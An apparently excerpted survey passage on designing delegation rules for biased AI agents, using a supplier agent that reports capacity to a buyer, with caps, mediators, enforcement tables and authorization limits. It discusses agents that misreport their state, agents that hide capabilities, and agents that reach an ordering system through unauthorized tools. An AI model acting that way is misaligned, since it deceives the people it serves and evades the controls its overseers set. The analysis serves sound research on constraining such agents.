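If the designer knows only an upper limit on the bias, and nothing about how likely each state is, it can minimize the worst-case loss. *Delegation without Priors* shows that the rule described earlier, with a default order and a randomly drawn range of higher ones, is still the best if the designer sets it for the highest possible bias, even when the bias depends on the state in a way the designer can't predict. But with an upper limit of 0.12, the rule guarantees a loss of no more than 0.01439, compared with 0.0144 for letting the supplier choose any order up to 1, so randomizing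 helps very little unless the possible bias is much larger.

A designer may also not know what a dishonest adviser wants. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume that an adviser reports truthfully with a known probability and could otherwise say anything. Under this assumption, the decision rule with the best worst-case result accepts the adviser's stated beliefs within a region and replaces more extreme ones with the nearest belief on the region's edge. This works much like a cap, but the designer has to know how often advisers are honest instead of how biased they are.

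In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study an AI that makes decisions such as which patients to treat, and whose objective may or may not match the designer's. The designer limits both the share of people the AI may treat and how informative its inputs are. The best limits on the inputs are lopsided. For example, the AI might get good information about who will benefit from treatment but poor information about who will be harmed.

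Cheap talk can be much more sensitive to uncertainty about motives. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) covers senders that rank the receiver's actions in the same way in every state, or nearly so. It describes a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in one class of these games, no informative equilibrium survives if the receiver is even slightly unsure of the sender's preferences. The supplier in the running example differs from these senders because its ideal order rises with its capacity.

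If agents add their bias to the true state, as the language models did, uncertainty about the bias adds little to the receiver's loss. With biases of 0.04 and 0.12 equally common, a calibrated receiver subtracts 0.08 from most reports and has a loss of about 0.0015. This loss is lower than under any of the rules above, but it lasts only while the agents don't react to the discount.

### Who has to keep to the rule

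| Arrangement | Who must keep to a rule | How a protocol could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-placed labels | Nobody | Not needed; a schema defines the labels |
| Mediator | The mediator, which must garble reports at the right rate | Run published code and block other channels between the agents |
| Cap on orders | The buyer | Place the order directly from the report |
| Coarse observation | The supplier, which must keep the exact figure from its agent | Give the agent credentials that return only a range |

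At the right split, neither side gains by departing from the labels' stated meanings, so the designer doesn't have to enforce them. This is the labels' main advantage over arrangements with much lower losses.

A cap needs what Goltsman and colleagues call arbitration, in which the receiver must take the action the rule selects. Under mediation the receiver chooses its own action, so the designer has to control only the mediator. But a cheating mediator would be hard to catch. At b = 0.08, the best mediator garbles only about one in 134 of the reports above its lowest cell. An auditor with a few hundred records could hardly tell whether that rate was right, and would have to inspect the mediator's code instead.

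For biases up to 1/8, the two agents don't need a mediator if they use the two-round conversation described earlier, which requires a coin toss that neither can control. A protocol could provide one by making each agent submit a sealed random number before either number is revealed.

Limits on data access are harder for a buyer to verify, because the data belong to the supplier. The supplier gains from such a limit on average, but its agent can still gain in a particular exchange by looking up the exact figure. Lyu and Suen note that a sender that can't commit to limits on what it learns is equivalent to a fully informed one, since it might as well learn everything. A promise in the supplier's system prompt therefore gives the buyer little assurance. An outside inventory service that releases only ranges would be more convincing, as long as the agent can't get the exact figure another way.

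Which payments a designer can use depends on what it can measure. To use the price on orders described earlier, it needs a record of the orders and a good estimate of b, and to penalize false reports it needs to know the true capacity. In Bergemann and colleagues' classification, rewards are useless if the designer can measure neither the action nor the state. If it can measure both exactly, it can price every combination of the two and get the outcome it wants.

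Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may not need outside enforcement. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a repeated version of the running example in which the sender tells the truth and the receiver chooses an action between their two ideals. Each side keeps to this because the other would punish a deviation, using only punishments that the two wouldn't later agree to call off. Because of that restriction, the receiver's best result gets worse as the bias grows, but it stays better than babbling at any level of bias.

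### If the buyer has information of its own

The running example assumes that the buyer knows nothing about capacity except what the supplier reports. In practice, the buyer's agent might also have past delivery records or news about the factory.

Suppose b = 0.12 and the buyer's own records show whether capacity is above or below 1/2. Cheap talk then happens separately within each half. The bias is twice as large relative to the remaining range, so the best equilibrium divides each half into cells of width 0.01 and 0.49. The buyer's loss is 0.0196, compared with 0.0208 if it ignored the messages. Listening therefore reduces the loss by only 0.0012 when the buyer has the records, compared with 0.0481 when it doesn't. The records still help the buyer overall, because its loss would be 0.0352 without them.

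The buyer can make better use of the same records by setting a cap. A cap of 0.38 for the lower half and 0.88 for the upper half reduces the buyer's loss from 0.0121 to 0.0098.

This crowding out seems to be common. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) reports that in most earlier models, better-informed receivers get coarser messages. In one two-state model, a sufficiently well-informed receiver gets no information from the sender even when their preferences are close.

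In their own work, they study whether an equilibrium survives when the receiver has only a trace of private information. In one example, states A and B are equally likely, and a policymaker adopts the policy that matches a state only if at least 60% sure of that state. An adviser who knows the state gets a payoff of 3 if the policymaker adopts policy A, 4 for policy B and 1 for neither, whatever the state.

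In the adviser's best equilibrium, it says "B" always in state B and two-thirds of the time in state A. After hearing "B", the policymaker is 60% sure the state is B, so he is indifferent between policy B and doing nothing. He then adopts policy B two-thirds of the time, so either message earns the adviser 3. If the policymaker also gets a very weak private signal, slightly different probabilities restore the equilibrium. The adviser has to be indifferent only in state A, since it always says "B" in state B.

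If there is also a policy that gives the adviser nothing and that the policymaker prefers when at least 80% sure of A, the adviser can no longer let "A" reveal the state. To earn 3, it has to use both messages in both states, so it must be indifferent between them in each state. But a policymaker with his own signal of the state, however weak, adopts policy B more often when the state is B, which makes the message "B" more attractive in that state. The adviser then can't be indifferent in both states, so the equilibrium worth 3 no longer exists, though one worth 2 remains.

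Arieli and colleagues prove that, in games of this kind, the adviser's best result survives only if the adviser could get the same result without communicating or if one of its messages fully reveals a state. The labels in the running example should be less fragile, because only a supplier exactly on the boundary has to be indifferent. A weak signal should shift the boundary slightly and leave the equilibrium intact.

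### Separate controls on reports and actions

In the running example, the supplier's agent only sends a report. Real agents may also place orders, call tools or write to other systems, and they may learn more after reporting. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) builds on work by Bergemann and colleagues to set out a framework for such cases. It treats an agent's reports, capabilities and authorizations separately. Evidence limits what the agent can claim, its capabilities are the actions it is able to take, and its authorizations are the actions the protocol permits. The agent chooses an action that it is both able and permitted to take.

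Suppose the supplier's agent can place orders itself, and the designer wants no order above 0.92. Limiting the number in the agent's report isn't enough if the agent can also reach the ordering system through another tool, so the designer has to restrict which orders the agent is authorized to place. The designer also shouldn't rely on the agent's word that it has no such tool, because an agent can hide a capability.

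The designer also has to judge each report together with the action it makes possible. For example, let b = 0.08, and suppose the supplier's agent first reports which sixth of the range its capacity is in. The protocol authorizes any order within that sixth, and the agent then learns the exact capacity and places the order. An agent that reports the next sixth up can place larger orders, but it may be unable to place one as small as it wants. Its average loss is 0.0010 if it is honest and 0.0013 if it overstates, so it reports truthfully.

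The buyer's loss under this scheme is 0.0044, compared with 0.0057 under a single cap and 0.0023 if the protocol placed a fixed order for each cell. If the agent learns the exact capacity before it reports, it picks whichever cell contains its ideal order, and the buyer's loss rises to 0.0061. The buyer's loss therefore depends on when the agent gets its data, even when the available reports and authorizations are the same.

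Tian also lets current reports and outcomes affect later authorizations, so the designer can reward honesty without payments. Suppose the buyer always places a fixed order for each of the six cells and learns the true capacity after each delivery. If it catches a false report, it returns permanently to ordinary cheap talk. A supplier whose agent has looked up the exact figure can gain at most 0.0267 from one false report, but would then lose an extra 0.0240 in every later exchange. The supplier stays honest if it values the next exchange at least 53% as much as the current one.
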